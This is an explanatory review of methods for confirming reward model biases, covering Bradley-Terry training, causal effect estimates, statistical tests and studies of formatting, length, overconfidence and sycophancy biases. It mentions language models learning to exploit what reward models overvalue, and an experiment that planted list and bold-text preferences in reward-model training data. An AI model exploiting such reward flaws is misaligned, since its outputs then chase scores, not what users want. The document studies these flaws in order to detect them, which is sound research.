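# Confirming suspected reward model biases with controlled edits and statistical tests

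## Why a link between a feature and a high score does not prove a bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write many responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

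A language model can learn to produce whatever its reward model overvalues. Researchers call such an unwanted preference in the reward model a bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, most of them near the state of the art, and still found distorted scoring related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts). *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open-weight reward model often gave answers about politics a higher score when they had three spaces between words instead of one. Anyone can look through high-scoring answers and notice a shared feature, but it takes a controlled edit and a statistical test to show that the reward model favors that feature and not something else that comes along with it.

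### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to grade one answer on a scale, so the training data usually consist of pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

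$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's probability rises to about 77% when the difference is 1.2 and about 95% when it is 3. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, summed over all the pairs. A chosen answer adds 0.26 to this sum if it scores 1.2 above the rejected answer, and 1.46 if it scores 1.2 below. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

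The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the result. Adding a different constant for each prompt does not change it either, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A cooking answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 2.

The formula also doesn't account for why annotators chose a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training examples behind several popular reward models and found that, when only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. The annotators may have liked lists, or the better answers may have happened to contain more of them. In both cases, a reward model that adds a little to the score for every list will fit the data somewhat better.

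### Comparing averages

An attribute is a feature of a response that someone can describe in words and judge present or absent, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'". For an attribute $A$, $A=1$ means that a response has it and $A=0$ means that it does not. A person or a search tool flags an attribute as a candidate bias when the reward model seems to favour it although people do not want it.

The obvious way to check a candidate is to take a pile of scored responses, sort them by the attribute, and subtract one average from the other:

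$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \text{mean reward where } A=1 \;-\; \text{mean reward where } A=0$$

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimator and illustrates its failure with sentiment and typos. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a reward model gives every cleanly spelled film review 3.0 and every review with typos 1.0, and ignores everything else, including whether the reviewer liked the film. Suppose also that the angry reviewers made typos.

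| | Clean (score 3.0) | With typos (score 1.0) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive reviews | 90 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 100 negative reviews | 40 | 60 | 1.8 |

The average scores differ by 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% preference for positive reviews under the Bradley–Terry formula, even though a review's sentiment has no effect on its score.

The same mechanism can hide a real effect. Suppose the model adds 1.0 for positive sentiment, and the typos are swapped so that 60 of the positive reviews have them but only 10 of the negative ones do. Both averages come out at 2.8, so the analyst sees no difference.

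An analyst who knew about the typos could get the right answer by comparing only reviews without them. But text varies in more ways than anyone can list, and analysts can correct only for features they have thought of. Restricting the comparison to responses to the same prompt removes arbitrary score differences between prompts, but the longer answers to a prompt may still be better informed. Wang and colleagues consider a within-prompt comparison but set it aside for a more practical reason: many attributes hardly ever occur. None of the ordinary responses they sampled on political questions had triple spaces, so there was no average score to compute for responses with them.

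Reber and colleagues reproduced the typo problem with a real reward model. They scrambled the spelling only in film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening letter affected the reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero, but the naive estimate became more negative as they scrambled more words. One review scored −7.6 with typos and −5.6 without them, and the clean version scored −5.6 whether it opened with a vowel or a consonant.

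The error also matters on ordinary data. Across several high-ranking reward models, the same team found much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness with the naive estimator than with their causal one. They suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be largely an artefact of naive measurement, which probably goes too far as a general claim. Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct answers to the same mathematics problems and found significant length effects in all five of their models, although several of the newer ones penalised long answers. Length does affect rewards, but an analyst can only measure the size and direction of the effect with a comparison that holds the rest of the answer constant.

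*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often plausible explanations for a score difference hold up. The researchers showed the language model GPT-4o pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring one marked, and had it name the behaviours behind the difference. They then edited the responses to test each explanation. If it was right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's reward. For three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that an explanation can often be wrong even when it is based on both responses and their ranking.

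### The causal question

What the naive comparison leaves open is a question about cause: how would the score of a response change if this attribute changed and nothing else did? Statisticians have a notation for such questions, which they first developed for randomised experiments. Let $X$ be a prompt, $Y(1)$ the response with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ the same response without it, alike in topic, tone, spelling and everything else. The average treatment effect (ATE) of the attribute on the reward $R$ is

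$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and responses. In the table of film reviews the ATE of positive sentiment is 0, since changing the sentiment of any single review leaves its score where it was.

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A reward model can score a response both with and without an attribute, because it can score any text and somebody can write the other version. Two responses to the same prompt that are meant to differ only in one attribute form a counterfactual pair. Wang and colleagues define the bias strength of an attribute as the mean reward with it minus the mean reward without it, over many such pairs. If the responses in each pair really do differ only in that attribute, bias strength estimates its average treatment effect (ATE).

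Some attributes are easier to change in isolation than others. A few lines of code could triple the spaces in a text without changing anything else. Making a text "more helpful" means changing what it says, and Reber and colleagues point out that the wording of the editing instruction then partly determines which attribute the experiment tests. Most studies use a language model, the rewriter, to make the edits, and it tends to correct spelling and tidy formatting as well. One remedy is to rewrite each response twice so that these unwanted changes cancel.

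The ATE also averages over two groups of responses that may behave differently. Two narrower quantities keep them apart:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid A=1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid A=0\big]$$

The ATT, the effect on the treated, is the attribute's average effect on responses that already have it, and an experimenter measures it by removing the attribute. The ATU, the effect on the untreated, is the average effect on responses that lack it, measured by adding it. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of responses. Suppose 30% of answers contain a list, removing it lowers their scores by 0.8 on average, and adding a list to the other 70% lowers their scores by 0.2. The ATT is then +0.8, the ATU −0.2, and the ATE 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.10. Reporting only the ATE would suggest that lists slightly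 raise scores in general, when they raise scores on average in answers that already had them and lower scores on average in the rest.

The ATU often seems the more relevant of the two for training, where the worry is that a language model will start adding a feature to answers that did not have it. Wang and colleagues also measure roughly this in practice. Most of their attributes are rare in ordinary responses, so they save money by using the untouched response as the version without the attribute.

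### When a preference is a bias

Developers want reward models to favour some attributes. For example, an edit that adds an error to a correct answer should lower its score, and that effect is causal but harmless. Confirming a bias therefore requires showing both that the reward model favours the attribute and that people do not want the attribute.

Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if its bias strength is above zero and its judge win rate is below one half. The judge win rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response with the attribute, with ties counting one half. This judge stands in for people. In their search, minor typos lowered the reward by 0.40 on average, and the judge preferred the version with typos in 6% of pairs, so the reward model and the judge agreed. Triple spaces met both conditions, since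 they raised the reward by 0.41 and had a judge win rate of 3%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' preferences with those of human annotators, and their results show why a model's preference for a feature does not by itself prove a bias. The models preferred the more structured version of an answer in 89.5% of pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and for answers full of jargon, the disagreement was above 50%.

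"People do not want it" can also need a more precise definition. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to be sensitive to length, but with correctness held fixed, wordiness alone should not lead it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

### Four statistical terms

The difference in reward varies from pair to pair, so its mean over a sample will almost never be exactly zero, even for an attribute with no effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the differences across 100 counterfactual pairs have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation (their typical spread around the mean) of 1.5.

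The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the true mean difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. In the example it is about 0.009. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.9% chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that misreading first among 25.

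The 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.10 to 0.70. It contains the possible true effects that the same kind of test would not reject at the 0.05 level. If researchers repeated the whole study many times under valid assumptions, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect.

Effect size is the magnitude of the difference. Bias strength expresses it in reward units, but those units have no common scale across reward models. Cohen's d instead divides the mean difference by a standard deviation. Using the standard deviation of the differences gives 0.4 / 1.5, or about 0.27. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward difference into a preference probability, and a difference of 0.4 corresponds to 60%.

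A small p-value does not imply a large effect, because the p-value also depends on the number of observations. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* compares two groups with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 observations in each group and 0.000001 with 300. In the reward example, a mean difference of only 0.04, which corresponds to a preference of 51%, would give nearly the same p-value as before if there were 10,000 pairs. For this reason, Mondal, Sukrita and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values*, recommend looking at the size of an effect and its confidence interval before the p-value.

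The definition requires "every other assumption" to be true, and Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value does not identify which assumption is wrong. One assumption is that nobody picked the result because its p-value was small, which is why a search through hundreds of candidates needs a correction. Another, needed to interpret the result as the effect of an attribute, is that the two sets of responses differ in nothing else that affects the reward. The 200 film reviews violate this second assumption. An ordinary test on their scores puts the difference between positive and negative reviews at 1.0, with a confidence interval from about 0.77 to 1.23 and a p-value below one in a billion, even though the true effect of sentiment is zero.

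## Edited text pairs before reward models, 2018 to 2022

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in one sound, such as "bat" and "pat", to work out which sounds matter in a language. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers in two fields applied a similar method to longer texts. Computer scientists edited the inputs of text classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews) to find out which features changed the output. Political scientists edited short descriptions of events to find out which facts changed readers' opinions. Both groups ran into many of the difficulties that arise in testing reward models, though neither was studying reward models.

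### Reviews rewritten by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online crowd workers to edit about 2,500 film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones became positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

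The researchers then used unedited reviews to train a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. It classified 80% of unedited test reviews correctly but only 51% of edited ones, which is close to chance. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers had no reason to change those words, so a review edited to praise a horror film still contained "horror". Genre skewed the classifier's predictions much as typos can skew a comparison of average rewards. When the researchers added the edited reviews to the training data, the augmentation in the paper's title, accuracy rose to 84% on unedited reviews and 87% on edited ones.

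In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had specialists, usually the people who had built the dataset, edit the test examples. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example, usually with a different correct answer from the original. For instance, replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of events. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and model scores fell on all ten. On film reviews, a classifier built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, a strong system fell from 79.9 to 54.2 points out of 100.

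If an edited text is harder or clumsier than the original, a lower score is weak evidence about the model. Gardner and colleagues therefore took four of the tests themselves, each on examples that someone else had edited. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can track who or what a phrase refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so harder texts may explain part of the model's 15-point drop there. They also kept models out of the editing process, because an editor who sees a model's answers will tend to make edits that cause that particular model to fail.

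### Changing what should not matter

Both projects mostly made edits that should change the answer, whereas a test for bias usually needs edits that should not. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included such edits in CheckList, a method and toolkit for testing language software. Users write sentence templates or simple programs that generate many test cases. In an invariance test, the edit should leave the output unchanged, such as when one place name is swapped for another. In a directional test, the output may move only one way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the software rate the tweet as more positive.

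Google's commercial sentiment service failed both kinds of test. Swapping place names changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, not counting changes in probability of 0.1 or less. Adding a negative phrase made 34.6% of tweets look more positive. The team behind Microsoft's rival service had already tested it extensively, but found many previously unknown bugs after a session of about five hours with CheckList. A program can make these edits with almost no effort and leave every other character alone, but only when somebody can write the edit as a rule. Swapping names or scrambling letters is possible this way, but a program cannot easily make a review more sarcastic.

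While CheckList counts failures, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measures how large an effect each change had. The team started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowd workers to make one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent while keeping the rest. For example, a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about the waiter might be edited to call the lobster terrible, with the other opinions unchanged. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Later work on reward models uses a similar measure called fidelity, which is the share of edited responses that contain the attribute the edit was meant to add.

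The researchers then averaged the change in a classifier's output over pairs of texts, just as bias strength averages the change in reward. People had also rated the texts, so the average change in their ratings provides a standard of comparison for the classifier. The table gives the change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
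| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but service affected the classifier's ratings by almost half a star more than it affected people's. Tests for reward model bias are meant to detect this kind of gap. The comparison is rough because the two averages may not cover the same pairs.

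The researchers counted two texts as a pair only if their labels differed on a single aspect. This rule excludes an edit that improves both the food and the service, but not one that improves only the food and also makes the review longer or more polished.

### Information equivalence

Political scientists often use vignette experiments. They write two versions of a short scenario, give each reader one version at random, and compare the answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that the comparison can mislead even when the two versions differ in a single stated fact, because readers use that fact to guess at others. If $Z_i$ is the version that reader $i$ sees and $B_i$ is what the reader believes about the background of the scenario, the versions are information equivalent when

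$$B_i(Z_i=1) = B_i(Z_i=0) \quad \text{for every reader } i$$

Suppose that readers are told a country is building nuclear weapons and are asked whether they would support attacking it. One version of the scenario calls the country a democracy and the other does not. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that readers care only about alliances, and that 20% would support attacking an ally and 50% would support attacking any other country. Neither version mentions alliances, but 70% of readers assume that the democracy is an ally and only 30% assume this of the other country. Support for an attack is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29% for the democracy and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50 = 41% for the other country. The experiment shows a 12-point effect of democracy even though readers care only about alliances.

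Dafoe and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with 3,080 Americans. To find out whether readers inferred things the text didn't state, they asked about ten background features of the country ten years earlier, so that readers would not see those features as results of its present form of government. Readers of the democracy version were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. With the basic scenario, the two groups' answers differed on all ten features at the 0.05 level.

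Telling readers to consider the situation in the abstract did not help. Stating the background facts reduced the differences, but mainly for those facts and closely related ones. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government. In one version, a gunman kills the president and the army seizes power. In the other, the president survives with a shoulder wound and the country remains a democracy. Readers were less willing to attack a democracy in every design, so the hidden inferences alone did not produce the original finding.

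A reward model learns from people's choices, so it may respond to whatever usually accompanies a phrase, even though it has no beliefs to survey. For example, adding a clinical trial citation to an answer also makes the answer resemble an expert's work. Checking the two texts for stray changes would not reveal this effect, because the citation is the only change.

### Latent treatments

*Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, by Fong and Grimmer, which appeared online in 2021, described a problem in the texts themselves. An experimenter can change the negativity of an advert only by changing its words, and new words may alter several features at once. Fong and Grimmer call such features latent treatments. One is the feature under study, and the others usually go unmeasured. Comparing average outcomes between two groups of texts correctly estimates the effect of the studied feature if the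 unmeasured features are equally common in both groups or do not affect the outcome. Assigning readers to texts at random does not guarantee either condition.

They illustrate this with made-up figures for the effect of negative campaign adverts on turnout. The table shows these figures for 100 adverts, with the turnout among people who saw each kind.

| | Not negative | Negative | Effect of negativity |
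|---|---|---|---|
| About policy | 50% (40 adverts) | 39% (10 adverts) | −11 points |
| Not about policy | 40% (20 adverts) | 35% (30 adverts) | −5 points |

Half the adverts are about policy, so the average effect of negativity is −8 points. But average turnout is 36.0% for the negative adverts and 46.7% for the others, a difference of −10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points come from policy content, which raises turnout and appears in only a quarter of the negative adverts but two thirds of the others. The arithmetic is the same as for film reviews with typos, except that here the error occurs even in a randomised experiment.

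Real experiments have had the same weakness. In one that Fong and Grimmer criticise, the treatment text appealed to ethnic identity to urge people to vote, while the comparison text urged them to recycle. Only the treatment text mentioned voting or the month of the election. Fong and Grimmer also reviewed 29 survey experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. They judged 66% open to this kind of confounding, and 97% used only one text for each condition.

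Their remedy is to write many versions of a text. To test whether Americans support protesters in Hong Kong more after reading about an earlier US commitment to the territory, they wrote the argument in 100 ways and mixed it with other arguments. The commitment argument raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020. Many of the texts also mentioned dates around 1990, which might have affected support separately. Because some versions had dates and others did not, the researchers could measure this feature afterwards and adjust for it, whereas with a single pair of texts they would have had to run the experiment again. The adjusted effects were 4.7 and 2.5 points.

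They also warn against adjusting for everything that changes. A harsh tone, for example, is part of what makes an advert negative, so an analyst who adjusts for tone removes part of the effect under study. Similarly, anyone testing whether a reward model favours detailed answers has to decide whether to adjust for length.

Researchers who use the same data to choose a feature and to test it also risk fitting chance patterns. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) warn of this in *How to make causal inferences using texts* and propose splitting the sample, using one part to discover features and the other to estimate their effects.

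### Costly hand edits and unreliable automatic ones

Writing edited texts by hand takes a lot of time. Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents per review. Gardner and colleagues' specialists needed one to three minutes per example for most datasets and 15 minutes for the grammatical analysis of sentences. At the crowd workers' speed and pay, testing 300 candidate biases on 100 pairs each would take 2,500 hours and cost $19,500.

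Careful human editors also sometimes changed more than the verdict. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both sets had about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so BERT must have detected something in the workers' writing other than the verdict. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Many different texts can therefore count as the same review with the opposite verdict, and a measured effect may depend on who wrote them.

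In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on pairs of similar sentences so that it could make a requested type of change, such as a negation, at a chosen place in a sentence. They report that this took around 70% less annotation effort than writing the edits by hand. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), participants in one experiment could not predict how a model would respond to sentences edited by *Polyjuice*. The survey notes that, to explain a particular model, users keep the edits that change its output most. This is a good way to find unexpected behaviour, but averaging over those edits would exaggerate the effect.

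*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice to generate 16 versions of each text, then filtered and ranked them and kept the best. If none was usable, the researchers repeated the process up to five times. They also deleted leftover placeholders from some of the edited texts before rating those texts.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits, whether made by people or programs, produce simplistic changes. Their looser rewrites sometimes made better training data than human edits did. But looser rewrites have a drawback for measuring the effect of one attribute, because more of the text can change along with it.

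*Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), another survey, describes handwritten edits as costly and notes that automatically generated ones could be inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues still called automatic generation a "work-in-progress". Researchers could check whether an edit had made the intended change by asking people to label the result, but they had not agreed on a test of whether the rest of the text had stayed the same. This gap mattered more once newer language models could produce thousands of fluent edits.

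## Testing biases that researchers chose by hand, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 language models could edit an answer in seconds, and several teams began testing reward models with counterfactual pairs. They started with short lists of features they suspected of causing bias. They took these features from earlier papers, counts in training data, and answers that models had misjudged.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

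Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, began with seven features: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are five countries". They measured each feature in the preferred and rejected responses of four preference datasets, and suspected a bias where the two clearly differed. In about 50,000 human choices between chatbot answers, for example, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160.

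Such counts have the same weakness as any comparison of averages, so the researchers made edited pairs for every feature except length. They had seven small language models answer real users' prompts, picked out answers that contained the feature, and removed it to make 200 pairs per feature. They then calculated how often each reward model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as one half. A reward model that ignored the feature would score about 50%. These are the results for three of the reward models.

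| Reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so ArmoRM may well be indifferent to lists and emojis, but it clearly isn't indifferent to bold text. Zhang and colleagues count only scores above 50% as biases, so they describe FsfairX as unbiased on emojis. But FsfairX preferred the version without emojis in 85% of pairs, a stronger preference than the one it showed for lists. The researchers did not ask people to compare the edited pairs, so the test cannot show whether people also prefer the versions without emojis.

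Some of these edits also change more than the feature being tested. Removing bold text only deletes a few formatting marks, but turning a list into prose requires new connecting words, and deleting a link can remove information the user wanted.

The third model in the table is a retrained version of FsfairX. *OffsetBias* (2024) collected wrong choices by several judge models, guessed which patterns had caused them, and named each pattern as a type of bias. It then retrained FsfairX on data meant to counter such biases, but did not explicitly address formatting. The retrained model's preference for bold text fell, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

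Zhang and colleagues also checked that their test could find a bias they had planted. They trained a reward model on data without any lists, and it preferred lists in 51% of pairs. They then added training pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without it. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the preference rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, the same two amounts raised the preference from 57.5% to 61% and 88%, respectively.

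The team then used a reward model with both planted biases to train a language model. The share of its answers with bold text rose from 0.4% to 23% or 27%, depending on the training method, and the share with lists rose from 27% to 47% or 56%. The planted pairs probably explain only part of these increases, because in a related experiment a reward model without them also made both formats more common.

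Programs can make some format changes exactly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) designed 28 changes by hand, such as adding spaces around punctuation or swapping neighbouring letters. They applied most of them to both responses in a pair, so that any loss of style would affect both and the ranking should stay the same. They also found that in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, every correct mathematics answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

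### Fifteen attributes written in advance

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) tested broader attributes. They showed GPT-4o pairs of scored responses and asked which attributes might explain the difference in scores. They grouped its suggestions, compared them with lists in earlier work, and settled on 15, including clarity, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity.

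For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a response and then rewrote the response around them. It had to make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring response better. The researchers recorded how often these edits reversed the reward model's ranking of the pair.

The instructions told GPT-4o to make the response better or worse overall, so a reversal in this test is not evidence of bias. In one example, a user asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the edit changes "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend". A good reward model should score the edited response lower. The reversal rates therefore show which qualities affect a model's ranking, whether or not they should. The results passed one plausibility check. Of the three small reward models in the main experiment, only one was trained on a dataset of harmful requests, and on those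 requests it responded most strongly to harmlessness and related attributes.

The edits were also large. Jiang and colleagues measured how many words changed, on a scale where 0 means the text is identical. For the dataset of harmful requests, where responses are short, the average was 0.65, and it was 0.81 when they dropped the instruction to stay close to the chosen words.

By reading the edits, Jiang and colleagues found a more specific possible bias. To make a response less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?", and in one example two reward models scored the edited reply higher. The researchers collected 110 such pairs and tested five models on them. One small model scored the rude version higher in 75% of pairs, the other two small models in 51% and 56%, and two larger models in 30% and 15%.

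The margin of error is about 9 points, so only the first model clearly preferred rudeness. Rudeness may not have affected the next two models' scores. That would be a milder fault, because a reward model like that would not reward a language model for becoming ruder. This follow-up is better evidence of bias than the survey of 15 attributes because the edit is narrow and most people would agree on which version is worse.

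### Comparing models with human raters

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only five features, but they also had people rate the edited pairs. The features were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure, and jargon came from real chatbot users. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 more.

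GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than the original answer and a single rewrite, so that GPT-4o's unwanted changes would largely cancel out.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward of the version with more of the feature minus the reward of the other version in pair $i$. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

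$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0]$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it does not. Skew is the share of pairs in which this happens. Unlike bias strength, it ignores how large the reward difference is. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

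Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, the researchers recruited 300 participants per feature through Prolific, a website for online studies. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those themselves. Excluding pairs that produced a tie or a three-way split leaves 85 to 98 pairs per feature. The published percentages seem to be based on these smaller sets. For example, people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, which is 30 out of 89.

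The four reward models were all trained on the same preference data, so their results don't count as four independent tests. On average, they preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

The gap between models and people is about 26 points for both length and jargon. The models favoured length, but they chose the plainer version slightly more often than the one with jargon, though much less often than people did. Wang and colleagues' definition of a bias requires a positive average reward difference, so length would probably count as one and jargon might not.

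The miscalibration rates (about 15% for structure, 41% for sycophancy, and over 50% for jargon and vagueness) are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models and the raters chose each version. If they had chosen independently on jargon, at their observed rates, they would have disagreed in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%, of pairs. A rate above 50% therefore means that the models' choices were almost useless for predicting which version people would choose. The low rate for structure is also less impressive than it looks, because two raters who each independently pick the structured version 89.5% of the time would disagree in only 19% of pairs.

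The raters often disagreed with each other too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that gives a pair 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote. The score for length was 71.9%, which implies that the vote was unanimous for only about 16% of those pairs. Some of the models' disagreement with the majority on length may therefore reflect noise in the votes. The gap in overall preference is more reliable, because random votes would pull the human figure towards 50% and make the gap smaller.

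Votes on vagueness were the most consistent, with about 57% unanimous, but these raters had designed the test and so knew its purpose. In the one vagueness pair that the researchers print, the specific answer is in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of labelled points. The models strongly preferred structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for that layout, although it is impossible to tell from one pair how common the problem was.

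Samples of this size can detect only large effects. When the researchers retrained the reward models to reduce the length bias, skew fell by 15.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 29.7.

### Older and newer biases in five stronger models

Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell which response was better without human raters. They tested one older reward model, based on the relatively small language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones. The table shows what they changed in each test.

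| Suspected bias | What changed | Controlled edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A language model made a correct solution two to three times longer | Yes, but a broad one |
| Overconfidence | The answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Yes |
| Sycophancy | The user's question included a suggested answer | Yes, to the prompt |
| Answer order | The correct option moved to another place in the question | Yes, to the prompt |
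| Model style | Nothing | No |

In the length test, the reward models chose between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in their concise versions and 477 in their long ones. Lengthening them raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.7%, but lowered the accuracy of all four newer models, in one case from 81.2% to 56.2%. The rewriter was told to add explanation and context, so the models may have reacted to the new material, or to mistakes in it, as well as to the length.

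The overconfidence test is the cleanest because the wording of the edit is fixed and nothing else in the answer changes. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The models usually scored the confident version of a wrong answer higher too, even though hedging should make a wrong answer better. One newer model scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7% of mathematics questions. Another newer model was an exception, scoring hedged wrong answers higher in 62.6% of cases on one dataset of factual questions. Because the test used a single phrase, it cannot show whether the models penalize uncertainty in general or just that phrase. Fong and Grimmer's remedy of writing many versions would help.

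To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Some of the original rankings may have been so close that any extra sentence would have reversed them, and adding a neutral sentence in the same place would show how many.

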